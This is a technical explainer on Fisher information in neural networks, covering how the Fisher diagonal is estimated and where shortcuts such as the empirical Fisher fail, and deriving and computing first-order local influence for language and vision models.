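The three-parameter example assumes constant logit sensitivities, so the first case applies and the second derivative of f with respect to c is 1.2. Deleting c therefore raises the loss even though the gradient with respect to c is zero. The second-order estimate of the increase is ½ × 1.2 × 0.2² = 0.024, and the exact increase is 0.027.

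In real networks the two matrices generally differ. The Hessian can have negative curvature in some directions, but F cannot. Martens also states that the two coincide in networks built from rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, because these units have no curvature except at zero. This is correct for the diagonal entries when each weight is used in only one place, but the off-diagonal entries for weights in different layers can differ. For example, the logit w₁w₂x is linear in each weight separately, but its mixed second derivative with respect to w₁ and w₂ is x. In transformers, attention and normalisation layers add curvature that can make the diagonals differ as well.

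### What the diagonal discards

For two parameters, the full expression is

δᵀFδ = F₁₁δ₁² + F₂₂δ₂² + 2F₁₂δ₁δ₂

The Fisher diagonal drops the last term. F₁₂ is the covariance of the two parameters' logit sensitivities, so it is large when both parameters move the logits in similar ways. It is 0.0024 for a and b, and zero for a and c.

| Change | Divergence from the full matrix | Divergence from the diagonal |
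|---|---|---|
| a up by 0.1, b up by 10 | 0.0048 | 0.0024 |
| a up by 0.1, b down by 10 | 0 | 0.0024 |
| a up by 0.1, c up by 0.1 | 0.0072 | 0.0072 |

When a and b both raise the logit of class 1, their effects add up and the diagonal gives only half the true figure. When they push the logit in opposite directions, their effects cancel and the output doesn't change, but the diagonal still predicts a change. With a hundred parameters that have the same effect, the diagonal would underestimate a joint change by a factor of 100. In experiments that zero thousands of weights at once, the sum of the weights' individual scores may therefore be far from their joint effect.

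The diagonal is used because the full Fisher matrix is so large. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, it has about 3 × 10¹⁸ entries. Checking one particular change δ does not require the full matrix. A single modified forward pass per input gives the rate at which each logit changes in the direction δ, and the variance of these rates under the model's probabilities is exactly δᵀFδ, including all interactions. The diagonal is useful for ranking every parameter, and this calculation can then test whether the parameters selected from the ranking matter as a group.

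### A test in language models

Picozzi checked the quadratic formula against the actual change in output in 11 language models with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Picozzi made small changes to the activations a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each network, and computed the predicted divergence before making each change, without fitting any constant. Across 99 combinations of model, depth and objective, the ratio of measured to predicted divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224.

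This is strong evidence that the formula works for small steps in real models, but the test did not involve weights. The derivation also applies to weights, though a weight acts at every position in a text, so the formula may stop being accurate at a different step size. Even for activations, it was less accurate for larger steps. In a related experiment, Picozzi used the matrix to predict how much less one kind of intervention would disturb the output than another. The measured advantage averaged 0.92 times the prediction for the smallest interventions and 0.76 times for interventions ten times as large.

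Another experiment tested deletion using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks an activation down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Picozzi set active features to zero in 303 cases in a model with 410 million parameters. The predicted divergences had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the measured ones, compared with 0.896 for a ranking by feature strength. The predictions therefore ranked the deletions almost perfectly, which is the purpose of sensitivity scores, although a rank correlation doesn't show that the predicted sizes were right.

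Across the same 303 deletions, the activation times its gradient was the best predictor of how much a deletion would change a chosen objective, with a correlation of 0.987. Its correlation with selectivity, the share of the total change in probabilities that fell on the chosen tokens, was only 0.506. The squared effect on the objective divided by δᵀFδ predicted selectivity better, with a correlation of 0.935, but its correlation with the size of the effect was only 0.525.

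## Estimating the Fisher diagonal in practice

Estimating the Fisher diagonal for generated text requires a sample of responses. Sampling is simple, but many implementations replace it with shortcuts that estimate a different quantity.

### Sampling answers from the model

Zhang and colleagues give a complete recipe:

1. Draw N prompts from the kind of text one cares about. Zhang and colleagues used 800 maths problems.
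2. Let the model write one response to each prompt, sampling every token from its full, unmodified probabilities.
3. Add up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in the response, including the one that ends it, and run one backward pass. This gives the log-probability gradient of the whole response, hᵢ, for every parameter i.
4. Square each hᵢ and add it to a running total for that parameter.
5. Divide the totals by N.

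In symbols, the estimate is

F̂ᵢ = (1/N) Σₙ hᵢ(xₙ, yₙ)²

Step 2 rules out the usual methods for making text more predictable, such as discarding unlikely tokens, because they draw answers from a different distribution, under which the log-probability gradients no longer average to zero.

Each prompt requires generating one response, of up to 4,096 tokens in this case, and running one forward and backward pass. Standard training software returns only the combined gradient of a batch, so the simplest implementation handles one response at a time. The running totals need one extra number per parameter. At 32-bit precision, that is 6.8 GB for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, and the weights and the current gradient each take up another 6.8 GB.

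Scoring only part of a model saves memory. *FisherEdit* scores one type of weight matrix in five layers of a model with 8 billion parameters. Scoring took 17.7 minutes for 1,000 exam questions on one GPU. The questions came with labels, so the model did not have to generate answers.

*Complete-SVD* (2026), a method for compressing language models, estimates the Fisher information without generating responses or relying on labels. It takes existing text from a calibration set (the sample of inputs used to compute the scores), computes the next-token probabilities at every position in one forward pass, and draws a token from them at each position. Given the text, these draws are independent, so the cross terms between positions average to zero, as they do for generated responses. This gives the Fisher information on existing text, which may rank parameters differently from the Fisher information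 on the model's own responses.

### Noise from one answer per prompt

In the three-parameter example, a single sampled answer gives c a score of 0, 1 or 9, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. These scores average to the correct value of 1.2, but c ranks below a in 60 percent of draws, because a always scores 0.16 or 0.36. With 800 inputs like this one, the standard error would be about 8 percent of the score for c and 1 percent for a.

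For a long response, hᵢ is the sum of many small contributions and may be roughly normally distributed. Its square then has a standard deviation of √2 times its mean, so the standard error of the estimate is about 5 percent with 800 responses and 20 percent with 50. Differences between prompts increase this error. The estimate can easily distinguish parameters whose scores differ by a factor of ten, but not parameters ranked close together.

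The noise is much worse when nearly all the Fisher information comes from rare answers. Take a parameter that affects only the logit of the likeliest answer, with a sensitivity of 1, and suppose that answer has probability P = 0.9999 on every prompt. The true score is 0.0001. With 800 sampled single-token answers, there is a 92 percent chance that no rival answer is sampled, and the estimate is then 10,000 times too low. If exactly one is sampled, the estimate is about 12 times too high.

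When there are few possible answers, one can remove this noise by computing the gradient for each answer and averaging the squared gradients, weighted by the model's probabilities. This takes one backward pass per answer, which is fine for "A", "B", "C" and "D" but impractical for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

### What the shortcuts estimate

The methods in common use differ in which label they use and when they square the gradient.

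| Method | Scores for a, b and c in the example | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over all answers | 0.24, 0.000024, 1.2 | Fisher diagonal, exact for each input |
| One sampled answer | Right on average | Fisher diagonal, with noise |
| Label from the data (class 1) | 0.16, 0.000016, 0 | Average squared loss gradient |
| Square of a batch's average gradient | Depends on the batch | For data labels and large batches, mostly the squared average gradient |
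| Optimiser's running average | Depends on the training run | The same, averaged over recent training steps |

The third method is the empirical Fisher:

F̃ᵢ = (1/N) Σₙ (∂ log P(yₙ | xₙ, θ) / ∂θᵢ)²

Here yₙ is the label for input xₙ. On a single input, the empirical Fisher is the squared gradient of the loss, so it misses parameter c entirely. If the label were class 3, the score for c would be 9 instead of 1.2. Some implementations replace the label with the model's most likely answer, which is also class 1 in the example, so they miss c as well.

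The empirical Fisher also weights inputs differently from the Fisher information. Consider a parameter that affects only the logit of the labelled answer, with a sensitivity of 1. If the model gives that answer probability P, the empirical Fisher is (1 − P)² and the Fisher information is P(1 − P). The empirical Fisher is therefore 1/99 of the Fisher information when P is 0.99, and 9 times the Fisher information when P is 0.1. Averaged over a dataset, it gives much more weight to examples that the model gets wrong, including mislabelled ones.

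A method's name does not reliably show which version of the Fisher it uses. *Numerical Optimizations for Weighted Low-rank Estimation on Language Model* (Hua, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) calls its compression method "True Fisher Weighted SVD", but the method uses squared gradients on data labels. The word "true" distinguishes it from an earlier method that gave every parameter in a matrix row the same importance.

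### Why the empirical Fisher does not measure curvature

In *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) argue that the empirical Fisher does not generally carry second-order information. Its labels come from the data rather than the model, so despite its name, it isn't a sampling estimate of the Fisher information.

Their simplest example is least-squares regression. Suppose a model predicts θx for an input x with correct value y, and the loss is half the squared error, ½(θx − y)². The second derivative of the loss with respect to θ is x², whatever the error is. The Fisher information is also x² if one treats the prediction as the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1. The empirical Fisher is x² times the squared error, so it mostly reflects how wrong the model is. For x = 2, the curvature is 4, but the empirical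 Fisher is 36 when the error is 3, 0.04 when it is 0.1, and zero when the model is exactly right.

Kunstner and colleagues conclude that the empirical Fisher lacks the approximation guarantee that makes the usual generalised Gauss–Newton matrix useful, although one defence of it is that it technically fits the same definition. The usual matrix drops the curvature of the logits, a term that shrinks as the predictions approach the labels. The empirical Fisher instead drops the curvature of the labelled answer's probability P, which is multiplied by −1/P, a factor that can never reach zero.

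Another defence is that the two agree once the model fits the data well. This is true under two conditions:

- Some setting of the parameters reproduces the true frequencies of the labels for every input.
- There is enough data, relative to the flexibility of the model, to find that setting.

When a model has learned the true label frequencies, the labels in the data behave like samples from the model. A low training loss doesn't guarantee this, since a large network can fit nearly every training label without having learned those frequencies. High accuracy doesn't guarantee it either. Kunstner and colleagues fitted logistic regression, a linear classifier, to 1,000 points from two clouds. At the minimum, the empirical Fisher was a good approximation when the clouds had the same shape, as the model implicitly assumes, but a poor one when the shapes differed, even though accuracy rose from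 73 percent to at least 85 percent.

There is little reason to expect either condition to hold for a pretrained language model and an unrelated calibration set. *Less is MoE* (2026), which uses the empirical Fisher to choose which subnetworks of a language model to remove, acknowledges that the bias can be "non-negligible" in this setting.

This argument is convincing about curvature, but a poor measure of curvature may still give a useful ranking. Kunstner and colleagues accept that methods based on the empirical Fisher often work, and suggest that it captures how noisy the gradients are. Saving compute is a weak reason to prefer the empirical Fisher, though, because for a classifier, using one label sampled from the model takes a single backward pass, the same as using the label in the data.

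### Squaring after averaging

Since training software returns the combined gradient of a batch, it is tempting to square that. Suppose that a parameter's gradient on labelled examples has mean μ and variance σ². For independent examples in batches of size B, the expected values are:

- Average of the squared gradients: μ² + σ²
- Square of the average gradient: μ² + σ²/B

Squaring batch-averaged gradients instead of averaging the squares of per-example gradients can reverse a ranking. Suppose one weight has a gradient of 0.1 on every example, and another has 0.4 on half of them and −0.4 on the other half. The averages of the per-example squares are 0.01 and 0.16, so the second weight ranks higher. With batches of 128, the expected squares of the batch averages are 0.01 and 0.00125, so the first weight ranks higher.

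With labels sampled from the model, μ is zero for every input. B times the squared average gradient is then an unbiased estimate of the Fisher information, as Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Fishers for Free?*. With data labels, μ is close to zero only for a well-trained model on its own training data. In that case, squaring the average gradient gives roughly the empirical Fisher divided by B, which preserves the ranking.

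*On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compared these methods in elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to parameters that have high Fisher information on earlier tasks. Each test split the ten classes of an image dataset, either MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10 (small photographs), into five tasks of two classes. The table gives the average final accuracy over 30 runs, using the best penalty strength for each method.

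| Method | MNIST accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over all answers | 99.12 | 84.91 | 972 |
| The same, on 500 examples | 98.93 | 84.57 | 668 |
| One sampled answer | 99.12 | 83.77 | 817 |
| Data label | 99.12 | 83.28 | 817 |
| Squared batch gradient (128 examples) | 99.11 | 83.38 | 667 |
| No penalty | 85.41 | 69.53 | 627 |

All five methods captured most of the benefit. Van de Ven concludes that exact computation is better and that, when computing power is limited, using fewer examples is preferable to approximating. The CIFAR-10 results only weakly support this, because the gap between the exact sum and the data label is 1.6 points and each method has a standard error of about 0.7 points.

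These tests also favor the shortcuts because each task has only two classes. The log-probability gradients for the two labels are multiples of the same difference in logit sensitivities, so on any one input, every choice of label ranks the parameters identically, and no parameter can behave like c.

On MNIST, the batch shortcut needed a penalty orders of magnitude stronger than the exact sum did, as expected if the shortcut makes the scores about B times smaller. Two popular continual-learning libraries use this shortcut, so copying a penalty strength from a paper that computed the scores differently can ruin the result.

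### Reusing the optimiser's running average

Adam, a widely used training algorithm, already stores a running average of squared gradients for every parameter:

v ← βv + (1 − β)(average gradient of the batch)²

Li and colleagues tested whether v can replace the Fisher diagonal without extra computation. Unlike the Fisher diagonal, v uses the data's labels, squares gradients after averaging them, and includes gradients from earlier versions of the model. With the usual β of 0.999, a gradient's weight falls to 37 percent of its initial value after 1,000 steps, so v mainly reflects about the last 1,000 steps, not the 10,000 that Li and colleagues state.

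They compared v with the empirical Fisher, which they call "the Fisher", and with a baseline that uses neither. Four of their six comparisons appear here, with accuracy or average benchmark scores in percent.

| Task | Empirical Fisher | Adam's running average | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging eight language models | 53.6 | 58.0 | 48.5 (equal weights) |
| Deleting 75 percent of an image classifier's weights | 64.8 | 63.9 | 58.8 (random deletion) |
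| Choosing which fine-tuned weights to keep | 82.4 | 82.3 | 73.2 (random choice) |
| Learning ten image tasks in sequence | 76.0 | 75.3 | 61.8 (no penalty) |

The running average did about as well as the empirical Fisher. It led in merging, but that lead reversed when Li and colleagues merged the most accurate checkpoint of each model instead of the final one. The empirical Fisher then scored 59.0 and the running average 55.1. They suspect that the running average is unreliable when training has been short.

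Loading v took less than a second, while computing the empirical Fisher took between 2.5 seconds and 14 hours, depending on the task. But v describes the data from the end of training, so one can't choose the prompts, and developers rarely release it with their models. Its scale also differs from the empirical Fisher's. This doesn't matter for rankings, but in the sequential image tasks, using v in the penalty without rescaling gave an accuracy of 61.5 percent, no better than using no penalty.

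### When a shortcut is good enough

For coarse choices, such as which quarter of the weights to keep, the low-compute methods capture most of the available benefit. The evidence comes mainly from comparing the performance of the resulting models with that of random choice or no protection, which are weak baselines. Li and colleagues compared v only with the empirical Fisher, not with the Fisher information.

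A shortcut is riskier when the score is meant to measure how far the whole output distribution moves, because parameters like c can then drop out of the ranking. The size of this problem in a particular model is easy to measure by computing the scores on the same inputs with data labels and with sampled labels, then comparing the two top-ranked groups.

### How the calibration set affects the ranking

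*FisherEdit* varied the number of exam questions used to estimate the empirical Fisher, then edited 975 facts in a language model with a penalty on changes to high-scoring weights. The average of three editing scores was 87.9 with 50 questions, 88.4 with 100, 88.7 with 500 or 1,000, and 88.4 with 2,000. A uniform penalty, which needs no calibration data, scored 87.7.

The paper's conclusion that 50 examples retain most of the benefit holds for its measure of how well unrelated facts survive, where 50 examples gave about two-thirds of the gain over the uniform penalty. On the average score, 50 examples gave only about a quarter of the gain, while 500 gave all of it. The differences among the larger samples mean little because the standard deviation between repeated runs was about 0.3.

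Useful edits don't require a stable ranking. *FisherEdit* recomputed the scores on the same questions after the edits. The rank correlation with the original scores was between 0.86 and 0.90 in each layer, but only 61 to 71 percent of the weights originally in the top 1 percent were still there. So the correlation across all the weights can be high even when many weights drop out of the top 1 percent.

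Zhang and colleagues found that 77 percent of the parameters in the top 1 percent were still there after 250 steps of reinforcement learning. They kept the 800 prompts fixed but sampled new responses, so the turnover reflects both changes in the model and sampling noise. Neither experiment shows how much the ranking changes when only the prompts change. To measure this, one can split the prompts into two halves, score the same model on each, and compute the overlap between the top groups.

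The scores depend on the content of the prompts as well as their number. A weight that acts only when the model reads code will score zero on a calibration set without code, however important it is for code. Because Zhang and colleagues do not divide by response length, a few long responses can dominate the scores.

*Calibration Language Shapes Block-Influence Pruning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) studies the choice of calibration data for a score that ranks whole layers and does not use Fisher information. It repeats each selection with five calibration subsets and includes the variation between them in the uncertainty. In one comparison on a Qwen model, two conditions led to different selections for only one of the five subsets, and the paper calls the result inconclusive. With a single subset, the comparison could have shown either a clear difference or none, depending on the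 subset used.

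## First-order local influence: definition, derivation and computation

First-order local influence (FI) is the squared change in the objective divided by the squared distance the output distribution moves, for a very small perturbation in the direction that maximizes this ratio. For a single parameter, FI equals the squared gradient of the objective divided by the Fisher information. The idea began in regression and was first applied to neural networks about thirty years later.

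### From regression diagnostics to neural networks

Cook (1986), in *Assessment of Local Influence*, wanted to know how much the results of a statistical analysis depend on assumptions that are only roughly right. A vector ω describes the possible departures from the assumptions, and ω₀ stands for no departure. For example, ω may contain the weight that each data point gets when one fits the model, with every weight equal to 1 at ω₀. After changing ω, one refits the model and computes the likelihood displacement:

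LD(ω) = 2[L(θ̂) − L(θ̂_ω)]

L is the log-probability of the data under the original model, θ̂ is the original estimate of the parameters, and θ̂_ω is the estimate after refitting. Since θ̂ maximises L, the displacement is zero at ω₀ and nonnegative elsewhere, so its gradient at ω₀ is zero. Cook therefore measured its curvature and looked for the direction in which it is greatest.

Cook's method can give very different results from deletion. In one of Cook's examples, deleting either of two data points would shift a fitted regression by the same amount. But the curvature is 0.02 for the point with unusual explanatory variables and a small error, and 6.9 for the point with ordinary explanatory variables and a large error, so a slightly wrong weight matters hundreds of times more for the second point.

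To perturb explanatory variables measured in different units, Cook multiplied each perturbation by a scale factor that the analyst had to choose. Zhu, Ibrahim and colleagues (2007), in *Perturbation Selection and Influence Measures in Local Influence Analysis*, instead measured the size of a perturbation by its Fisher information. They applied this to growth data from 298 infants, some of whom had many more clinic visits than others. The same change in the assumed variance is a larger perturbation for an infant with more visits. After correcting for this, they found four influential infants, including one with only four visits and one with only five, neither of whom had stood out before.

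Zhu and colleagues also wanted a measure for objectives whose gradient isn't zero. Cook's curvature is unreliable there because multiplying the objective f by a constant k can change which direction looks most influential. Their first-order measure uses the gradient, so multiplying f by k multiplies every score by k² and leaves the ranking unchanged.

Shu and Zhu applied the measure to neural-network classifiers. They perturbed the input or weights of a trained network directly, without refitting, whereas influence functions estimate the effect of retraining. A network usually has far more coordinates than classes, which makes the original formula fail, and their main technical contribution was a fix for this. They scored pixels, images, layers and whole networks. Dai and colleagues kept the definition and applied it to language and vision-language models, scoring components as small as single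 weights and embedding coordinates. They also proposed versions for generated text.

### The perturbation manifold

Take one input x and a trained network with parameters θ, and let ω be a vector of p perturbations to chosen coordinates of x or θ. For additive perturbations, ω₀ is the zero vector. Each ω gives an output distribution P(y | x, θ, ω). The perturbation manifold is the set of all the distributions one can reach:

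M = {P(· | x, θ, ω) : ω near ω₀}

With three classes, every distribution is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one class. Changing a alone traces a curve through the point (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), while changing a and c together covers a patch around it. The definition requires all the probabilities to be positive and to vary smoothly with ω.

To measure distances on the manifold, one uses a matrix called the metric:

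G(ω) = Σ_y P(y | x, θ, ω) ∇log P(y | x, θ, ω) ∇log P(y | x, θ, ω)ᵀ

The gradients are with respect to ω, so G is the Fisher matrix for the perturbation. If the perturbation is additive, G at ω₀ is the submatrix of the full Fisher matrix that corresponds to the chosen coordinates, computed on one input.

A path C is a smooth curve ω(t) that starts at ω₀ when t = 0. Its length up to time t is

S_C(t) = ∫₀ᵗ √(ω̇(s)ᵀ G(ω(s)) ω̇(s)) ds

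where ω̇ is the rate at which ω changes. The length adds up how far the output distribution moves, so a path along which the output never changes has length zero, however far the parameters travel. For a short path, S_C² is approximately twice the KL divergence.

### The definition

FI is the largest limiting ratio of squared change in the objective to squared distance:

FI(ω₀) = max_C lim_{t→0} [f(ω(t)) − f(ω₀)]² / S_C(t)²

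The objective is usually minus the log-probability of the predicted answer. In the three-parameter example, the ratio approaches its limit as the steps get smaller, if we use twice the KL divergence as the squared distance.

| Step | Ratio for a | Ratio for c |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.632 | 0.0028 |
| 0.01 | 0.663 | 0.00003 |
| Limit | 0.667 | 0 |

For a, the numerator and denominator shrink at the same rate, so the ratio settles at 0.667. For c, the objective changes only at second order, so the numerator shrinks much faster than the denominator. Because the numerator is squared, FI doesn't show whether a perturbation helps or harms the chosen answer.

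### Deriving the closed form

The definition involves every possible path, but only the initial direction of a path matters. Let h = ω̇(0). A Taylor expansion of the objective gives

f(ω(t)) − f(ω₀) = t ∇fᵀh + terms in t² and higher

and the squared length is

S_C(t)² = t² hᵀGh + terms in t³ and higher

Bends in the path affect only the higher terms. Dividing and letting t go to zero leaves

(∇fᵀh)² / (hᵀGh)

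The numerator and denominator are both quadratic in h, so the ratio depends only on the direction of h. Zhu and colleagues define their measure for a given direction by this ratio, and FI is its maximum over all directions.

Suppose for now that G is positive definite, meaning that every direction changes the output distribution. Then G has an invertible square root. Let u = G^(1/2)h and v = G^(−1/2)∇f. The ratio becomes (vᵀu)² / (uᵀu), and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this is at most vᵀv, with equality when u points along v. Therefore

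FI = ∇fᵀ G⁻¹ ∇f

The worst direction is h = G⁻¹∇f, or its opposite, which is the direction that natural gradient descent uses.

The same expression appears in hypothesis testing. Zhu and colleagues show that for one family of perturbations, with the log-likelihood ratio as the objective, the maximum is the score test statistic, which measures how strong the evidence for a nonzero perturbation is.

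The inverse of G accounts for interactions between parameters, so a group can score higher than any of its members. If the example also has a parameter d with logit sensitivities (0, 1, 0), increasing d raises only the logit of class 2. On its own, d has an FI of 0.3² / 0.21 = 0.429, and c has an FI of 0. Together they have an FI of 0.667. In the worst direction, d rises by four units for every unit that c falls. This raises the logits of classes 2 and 3 equally, which lowers the probability of class 1 without changing the ratio between the probabilities of the other two classes.

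A group's score is never lower than that of any of its members, because the group's possible directions include changing that member alone. Shu and Zhu note the same relation between a single layer and the whole network.

### One parameter at a time

For a single parameter i, G is one number, the parameter's Fisher information on the input x, and the formula becomes

FIᵢ(x) = gᵢ(x)² / Fᵢ(x)

| Parameter | Squared gradient | Fisher information | FI |
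|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.667 |
| b | 0.000016 | 0.000024 | 0.667 |
| c | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |

Parameter c scores zero despite its high Fisher information. The division cancels the difference in units between a and b, but it also removes the size of a parameter's effect from the score, so a parameter with a thousandth of a's effect could also score 0.667.

If a parameter has no effect on the output probabilities, the ratio is 0/0. The usual convention is to set FI to zero.

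The squared gradient and the Fisher information must be computed from the same input and the same set of answers. Dividing an average squared gradient by an average Fisher information gives a different score. Using the empirical Fisher as the denominator would make the score useless, because on one input whose label is the chosen answer, the empirical Fisher equals the squared gradient, and every parameter with a nonzero gradient would score exactly 1.

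### When there are more coordinates than answers

The formula with G⁻¹ fails when G is singular. As a single-input Fisher matrix, G has rank at most K − 1 when there are K possible answers, so it is singular for any group of K or more coordinates. Shu and Zhu give a slightly looser rank bound of K.

Dai and colleagues attribute the singularity of G to low-rank structure in the weights of language models. That structure may contribute, but the number of answers is enough to make G singular in any network. The problem rarely arises for single weights, where G is one number. G may also have full rank for a pixel with three colour values and a question with four answers.

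A singular G means that some perturbations cancel out, as when a rises by 0.1 and b falls by 10. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the analyst has introduced redundant perturbations, and recommend removing them. Shu and Zhu remove them automatically by switching to coordinates that cover only the directions in which the output changes.

This discards nothing relevant when f depends only on the output distribution. Suppose a direction n satisfies nᵀGn = 0. The left side is the sum over answers y of P(y) times the squared rate of change of log P(y) along n. Every P(y) is positive, so every rate is zero, including the rate for the chosen answer. The objective therefore doesn't change along n.

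To find the useful directions, place the vectors √P(y) ∇log P(y) side by side as the columns of a matrix L, with p rows and K columns. Then G = LLᵀ. The compact singular value decomposition writes L as

L = VΛUᵀ

The r columns of V are orthonormal directions in which the output moves. Λ is a diagonal matrix of the r positive singular values, which give the speed of movement in each direction. The r columns of U are also orthonormal, so G = VΛ²Vᵀ.

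In the new coordinates ν = ΛVᵀω, the metric is the identity matrix, so distances are ordinary distances. The gradient of f in these coordinates is Λ⁻¹Vᵀ∇f, and FI is its squared length:

FI = ∇fᵀ VΛ⁻²Vᵀ ∇f = ∇fᵀ G⁺ ∇f

The pseudoinverse G⁺ inverts G in the directions where G is nonzero and maps the other directions to zero. When G is invertible, G⁺ equals G⁻¹.

For a and b together, G is 0.24uuᵀ and the gradient is −0.4u, where u = (1, 0.01). The formula gives 0.16/0.24 = 0.667, the same as for either parameter alone. Adding the two separate scores would give 1.333 and count the same effect twice.

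Anyone implementing the method should use this formula or the one in Shu and Zhu's paper, because the version printed by Dai and colleagues mistakenly has B₀ᵀB₀ instead of B₀B₀ᵀ and contains a matrix R₀ that they never define.

### The computation in steps

For a group of p coordinates on one input, the computation runs as follows:

1. Choose the K possible answers and the objective, usually minus the log-probability of the predicted answer.
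2. Run the network forward to get the probabilities.
3. Run one backward pass per answer to get ∇log P(y) for the chosen coordinates.
4. Multiply each of these vectors by √P(y) and put them side by side to form L.
5. Compute the compact singular value decomposition of L, and drop singular values that are zero up to rounding error.
6. Compute z = Λ⁻¹Vᵀ∇f and add up the squares of its entries. The total is FI.

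Step 3 already computes ∇f, the negative gradient of the chosen answer's log-probability. It takes only K − 1 backward passes, because the weighted gradients sum to zero and the last one can be computed from the others.

First-order local influence can be computed without building G. For an image with 10,000 pixel values and ten classes, L has 100,000 entries, while G has 100 million. Shu and Zhu have published code for their experiments on two image datasets.

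For a single parameter, steps 4 to 6 reduce to summing P(y) times the squared gradient over the answers, then dividing the squared gradient of f by that sum. The same backward passes provide the gradients for every parameter in the model.

The cut-off in step 5 can produce a wrong FI when the group contains coordinates on very different scales. For b and c together, the singular values are 0.0049 and 1.095. A cut-off at 1 percent of the largest value would discard b and give an FI of 0 instead of 0.667. The same cut-off would give the right answer with a in place of b, so a poorly chosen cut-off can bring back the dependence on units that FI should remove.

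### Limiting the number of answers

The exact calculation needs a gradient for each answer, so it is practical only for a small set of answers. Dai and colleagues use the letters of a multiple-choice question, and also suggest grouping tokens by meaning, for example into neutral and offensive ones when testing for toxic language. The probability of each class is then the sum of its tokens' probabilities.

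This restriction changes the score as well as the amount of computation. Suppose a model gives "A", "B" and "C" probabilities of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 and spreads the remaining 0.9 over other tokens. Keeping only the three letters and rescaling gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A weight that raises all three logits by the same amount affects whether the model answers with a letter, so it has a Fisher information of 0.09 over the full vocabulary, but it has none over the three letters.

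Sampling answers from the model works well for the Fisher diagonal but is much less suitable here. With one sampled answer per input, the sample is often the predicted answer. The estimated Fisher information then equals the squared gradient, so the ratio is exactly 1 for every parameter with a nonzero gradient. A usable denominator would require many samples per input.

### Averaging over inputs

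FI depends on the input, because both the gradient and the metric do. That is what one wants for the pixels of a particular image. For weights, the 2025 preprint by Dai and colleagues defines an average FI, which one estimates by computing FI on each input in a dataset and taking the mean:

average FI = (1/n) Σₖ FI(xₖ)

This is an average of ratios, which can differ a lot from the ratio of the averages. Suppose a weight affects only the logit of the predicted answer, with a sensitivity of 1, and that answer has a probability of 0.99 on one input and 0.3 on another. The weight's FI is 0.01 on the confident input and 2.33 on the uncertain one, so the average is 1.17. Dividing the average squared gradient by the average Fisher information instead gives 2.23, because this weights each input by its Fisher information, which is much larger for the uncertain input.

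Because the division happens separately for each input, the simplest program processes one input at a time and stores three extra numbers per parameter: the gradient of the objective, the Fisher information on the current input, and the running total of FI.

For a group of weights, average FI can also overstate the damage that any single perturbation could do, because it takes the worst direction separately for each input, whereas an actual change to the weights is the same for all inputs. The average for a single weight doesn't have this problem, because the weight can only go up or down and both directions give the same ratio.

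### Versions for generated text

For generated text, Dai and colleagues define FI for the token at position l as the expected FI over the text that may come before it:

FI_l(z) = E[FI(z, y₁, …, y_{l−1})]

Here z is the prompt, and the model generates the earlier tokens. They combine the positions in two ways. The fixed-horizon version is the mean over the first L tokens:

FI^L(z) = (1/L) Σ_{l=1}^{L} FI_l(z)

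The discounted version covers responses of any length but gives less weight to later tokens:

FI^γ(z) = (1 − γ) Σ_{l=1}^{∞} γ^{l−1} FI_l(z)

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the first token has a weight of 10 percent and the first five together 41 percent. Dai and colleagues start their sum at l = 0, but tokens are numbered from 1, so the formula here shifts the exponent to match. Implementers also have to choose how to handle positions after the response ends, for instance by counting the missing tokens as zero.

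The instruction-following experiments used the fixed-horizon version with L = 5. For each prompt, FI was averaged over ten generated responses, each cut off before position l. Five tokens are only a few words, so the scores mostly reflect how a response begins. A weight that matters only for later steps of an argument could easily score low.

Dai and colleagues list the answer classes for their multiple-choice experiments but not for this one. Anyone repeating the work needs to know the classes, because using the full vocabulary would take an extreme amount of computation, and using any smaller set of tokens changes the scores.

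### Computational cost

Dai and colleagues compare how much computation FI and simpler scores require. In their notation, n is the number of inputs, d is the number of pixels or parameters to score, p is the number of coordinates in each (3 for a colour pixel, 1 for a weight), and r is the rank of G.

| Method | Order of cost |
|---|---|
| Jacobian norm | npd |
| Saliency map (attacker's version) | npd |
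| FI with a matrix inverse | np³d + npd |
| FI with the compact decomposition | np²rd + npd |

For weights, all four measures require the same order of computation. For pixels, Dai and colleagues estimate that FI should take about nine times as long as the Jacobian norm, but in practice it took about twice as long. In a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, FI took an average of 0.383 seconds per image over 100 images, the saliency map 0.196 and the Jacobian norm 0.194.

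The estimate of nine means little because it assumes that operations on a 3 × 3 matrix take as much computation as gradients through a huge network. More importantly, the formulas omit the number of answers, K, so the conclusion that FI and the Jacobian norm require the same computation for weights holds only if we treat K as a small constant.

The compact decomposition also saves no computation over the matrix inverse for a pixel whose G has full rank, since p²r then equals p³. It is useful for singular matrices and very large groups.

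### The invariance theorem

Shu and Zhu prove that FI stays the same when the perturbation ω is described in new coordinates φ, as long as the map from ω to φ is a diffeomorphism, meaning that it and its inverse are both smooth.

Let Ψ be the matrix of derivatives of ω with respect to φ at the unperturbed point. It is invertible, because the conversion is smooth both ways. By the chain rule, the gradient in the new coordinates is Ψᵀ∇f. The same rule applies to the log-probability gradients inside G, so the new metric is ΨᵀGΨ. For an invertible G,

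(Ψᵀ∇f)ᵀ (ΨᵀGΨ)⁻¹ (Ψᵀ∇f) = ∇fᵀ Ψ Ψ⁻¹ G⁻¹ (Ψᵀ)⁻¹ Ψᵀ ∇f = ∇fᵀG⁻¹∇f

If G is singular, one can compare directions instead. A direction h in the old coordinates corresponds to k = Ψ⁻¹h in the new ones. The change in the objective is the same because (Ψᵀ∇f)ᵀk = ∇fᵀh, and the squared distance is the same because kᵀΨᵀGΨk = hᵀGh. Every direction therefore keeps its ratio, so the largest ratio does not change either.

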